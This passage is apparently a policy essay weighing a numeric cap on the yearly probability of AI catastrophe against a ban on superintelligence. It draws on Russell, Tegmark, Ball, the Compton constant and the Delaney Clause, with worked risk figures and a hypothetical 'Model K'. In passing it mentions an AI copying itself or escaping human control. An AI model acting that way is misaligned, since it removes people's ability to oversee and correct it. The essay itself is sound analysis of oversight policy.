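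Russell has been more consistent about who should have to prove that AI systems are safe. His *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, said developers should demonstrate safety to regulators before release. It listed behaviours that developers should prove their systems would not exhibit, such as copying themselves, but set no maximum risk. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* describes a later version in which the developer must show that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold.

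The nuclear comparison is less reliable than it looks because sources give different figures for the accepted chance of a meltdown. Koch puts it at one in a million a year, ten times Whitworth's figure. Max Tegmark used one in 10,000 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a recorded debate with Dean Ball. If Russell had started from Tegmark's figure and kept the same ratio, his limit for extinction would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, a thousand times higher. Tegmark described his figure as a legal condition for building a reactor, but the US regulator treats it as a goal.

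Tegmark and three of his students proposed that companies estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, but Tegmark leaves open how low it must be. The term is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at "slightly less" than one in three million, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark estimates the danger from highly advanced AI at 90 percent. In the debate with Ball, he proposed letting independent experts decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms, as the FDA does for medicines.

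### The case for a cap

A cap on the probability of catastrophe would let governments treat different dangers consistently. At present a company's threshold for biological weapons might allow a hundred times more risk than its threshold for cyberattacks without anyone knowing. If a regulator expressed both thresholds in expected deaths, it could see which danger needed more work and compare AI with other industries.

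Because a regulator would set the cap in advance, a developer could not decide after finishing its model that the risk was acceptable. The developer could still choose its methods. A cap would treat a small distilled model and a huge one alike if they were equally dangerous, and it would not become outdated as training became more efficient. Tegmark expects it to reward safety research as well, since the first company to meet the standard would have the market to itself.

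Under a cap, the estimated risk can also change with new evidence, without a new law. Ball opposed SB 1047 in early 2024 because he doubted that simply training larger models would make them useful to someone planning a biological attack. He changed his mind that autumn because of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and later supported SB 53. Evidence of that kind would raise the estimated risk, and evidence that a safeguard worked would lower it.

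### The case for banning the act

All these advantages depend on having a credible estimate. In the debate, Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01 percent. The podcast's host reports that Ball later said he made the figure up on the spot because he thought the concept unserious. Tegmark's estimate of 90 percent is 9,000 times as high. The two may have had somewhat different disasters in mind, but that cannot explain much of the gap.

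Operating experience will not soon show whether the risk of catastrophe is below a proposed limit. By the statistical rule that applies to a model's test runs, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000. Confirming Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million with the same confidence would take about 300 million years.

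Aviation regulators check many separate claims about a plane, such as what the turbine blades are made of, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash, as Ball explained. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar approach for biological attacks, in which separate experts estimate the probability of each step from the idea to the release. But multiplying the probabilities also multiplies the errors. If the experts put each of five steps at 1 in 10, the combined probability is 1 in 100,000. If the correct figure for each step is 1 in 5, the true risk is 32 times higher, even though each expert was off by only a factor of two. For loss of control, there is no agreed list of steps to estimate.

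Developers also have a strong incentive to produce low estimates, and a cap strengthens it by making a business decision depend on the result. Outside assessors would help, but they would still have to choose among assumptions that nobody can check, and a company that disliked one assessor's estimate could try to hire another.

The remaining argument is that a mistake may be permanent. Tegmark accepted that societies learned to regulate cars by letting people drive them and then adding seat belts and speed limits, but pointed out that nobody treats hydrogen bombs that way. Ball agreed that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst cases, since no company could pay $100 trillion for a pandemic. But he disagreed that the danger justified acting first, because he had not seen a convincing account of how AI would cause extinction. He expected that by about 2030 some system would beat everyone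 at law and coding without posing that kind of threat, yet a ban could easily outlaw such a system.

### What a best estimate can hide

Suppose the cap is 1 in 10,000 a year and a developer's best estimate is 1 in 20,000. The developer appears to have met the cap, but it is so unsure of its methods that the true figure is equally likely to be 100 times lower than the estimate, equal to it, or 100 times higher.

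| Possible truth | Yearly risk | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.00002 percent |
| Equal to the estimate | 1 in 20,000 | 0.0017 percent |
| 100 times higher | 1 in 200 | 0.17 percent |

The average risk is about 0.17 percent, or 1 in 600, roughly 17 times the cap. Nearly all of it comes from the worst case. The optimistic case barely offsets this, because a risk that is already tiny cannot fall by much.

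A regulator should therefore apply a cap to the average rather than the best estimate. This would usefully encourage developers to reduce their uncertainty as well as make the model safer, since either could help them pass. In this example, the developer would have to show that the worst case had less than about a 1.5 percent chance of being true, down from 33 percent. Capping the average would also shift the argument to the part of the estimate with the least evidence. An opponent of almost any new technology can imagine a terrible outcome and give it a 2 percent chance, and the regulator would need a way to decide when that was reasonable.

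### What a ban leaves behind

A ban on superintelligence would still leave some risk of catastrophe, because someone might evade it. Suppose the chance of evasion is 5 percent, and a system built that way has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The remaining risk is 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times a cap of 1 in 10,000. To meet that cap, governments would have to cut the chance of evasion to 0.1 percent. To meet Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million, they would have to cut it to 1 in 10 million, which no inspection system could guarantee.

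The ban may still be worth having. If somebody would certainly have built the system without it, at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the ban cuts that risk by a factor of 20, to 0.5 percent. People can evade a cap too. If the chance of evasion is again 5 percent, and otherwise one law-abiding developer goes ahead at the average risk of 1 in 600 from the previous example, the total risk is about 0.66 percent, slightly higher than under the ban.

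The cap is less risky than the ban only if it reduces the chance of evasion, to below about 3.4 percent in this example. It might, because a company with a legal way to build has less reason to hide. But a legal industry also trains experts and spreads chips and methods, which help a secret project. Comparing a perfectly enforced ban with a badly enforced cap, or the reverse, assumes in advance which policy is safer.

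### A zero-risk rule for food

The United States has had a rule that allows no risk at all since 1958, when Congress passed the first Delaney Clause for food additives. Congress extended it to colours in 1960. Chemists then learned to detect ever smaller traces, and scientists came to understand much better how chemicals cause cancer (*The 37 year history of the Delaney Clause*, 1996). The rule caused particular trouble for pesticides, because residues in processed food had to meet a zero-cancer-risk standard while regulators judged the same residues on raw food more leniently (Mintzer and Osteen, *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*, 1997). The Environmental Protection Agency tried to remove the difference and failed (*Resolving the Delaney Paradox*, Resources). In 1996 Congress replaced both standards for pesticide residues with "a reasonable certainty of no harm" (EPA,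 *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*). The clause still applies to additives, which is why the FDA had to act against Red No. 3.

A ban on any model that gives any help to a weapon maker could run into the same problem as the Delaney Clause. Better tests would show that almost every model gives a little help, and officials would have to either ban useful products or decide how much help was too much. The comparison is weaker for superintelligence, because regulators could test additives on animals and withdraw one that proved harmful, and a trace of pesticide could not kill everyone at once. A fixed compute limit also becomes more lenient over time, whereas the Delaney Clause became stricter.

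### Do bans and caps come to the same thing?

A ban with a condition for lifting it needs a standard of acceptable risk, or nobody can tell when the condition is met. The superintelligence statement requires scientists to agree that development will be safe, which they cannot do without some idea of how much risk is acceptable. A cap on the probability of catastrophe stops everyone, as a ban would, if nobody can show they have met it. These similarities can make the dispute between the two sides seem to be only about wording.

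In a debate with Ball, Tegmark said that a law need not define superintelligence. It could instead require companies to show that the harms from a powerful system were acceptably small. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had other industries' licensing in mind. But Tegmark thought that nobody could yet make the safety case for superintelligence, and that waiting 20 years to do it properly would be fine.

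A cap on the probability of catastrophe works as a ban only if someone other than the developer judges the evidence and refuses when in doubt. A developer that makes its own estimate can write down 1 in 20,000 and go ahead. The cap must also apply before training, because a limit on release would not cover a model that a company never releases.

Even a strict cap on the probability of catastrophe would allow research that a ban would restrict. Ball thinks that testing whether superintelligence is safe requires building at least large parts of it, which only a specially authorised group could do under a ban. Under a cap, any company could keep gathering evidence as long as its experiments stayed within the limit. MIRI's draft would outlaw much of that research.

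A cap stops blocking a developer once the developer proves that its risk is below the limit, whereas a ban lasts until someone decides to lift it. The superintelligence statement also asks for public support before its ban is lifted, which no risk estimate can supply. The American bill and ControlAI's draft set no condition for lifting their bans on superintelligence, so they do not amount to a cap.

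Ball objects to both because he fears that any agency with the power to approve AI would come under pressure to protect threatened jobs and businesses, and would lock in today's assumptions. He says the FDA built its trials around average results in large groups and now struggles with treatments designed for one patient. A cap limited to mass deaths and loss of control would give such an agency less room to expand than a general duty to keep AI safe, though a later legislature could extend the cap to other harms.

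For current models, a cap seems worth trying in the limited role that Koessler and colleagues propose. Testers can measure some of the steps towards a biological or cyber attack, and others could at least challenge a bad estimate. For superintelligence, regulators cannot yet base decisions on a number, because the estimates differ by a factor of thousands and a mistake could be irreversible. Lawmakers who ban it could still write a maximum risk into the conditions for lifting the ban, along with who must estimate the risk and how to account for uncertainty. The evidence would be no easier to produce, but scientists would know what they had to show.

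### Model K

A cap of 1 in 10,000 a year would make Model K illegal to sell in its present form, since its developer estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000. The developer would need safeguards that removed 90 percent of the risk, or more if the regulator accounted for uncertainty in the estimate. If the true risk were equally likely to be a tenth of the estimate, equal to it, or ten times it, the average would be about 1 in 270, and the safeguards would have to remove about 97 percent.

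The developer might find it cheaper to hire a more optimistic expert. A careful expert could defend a figure of 1 in 10,000, ten times lower, and Model K would then meet the cap without any changes.

Russell's limit concerns extinction, so it would not settle the case of Model K, whose developer is estimating the chance of a smaller catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill about 1,000 people, the limits used in other industries are a closer guide. The most lenient of them, 1 in a million a year, is still 1,000 times lower than the developer's estimate.
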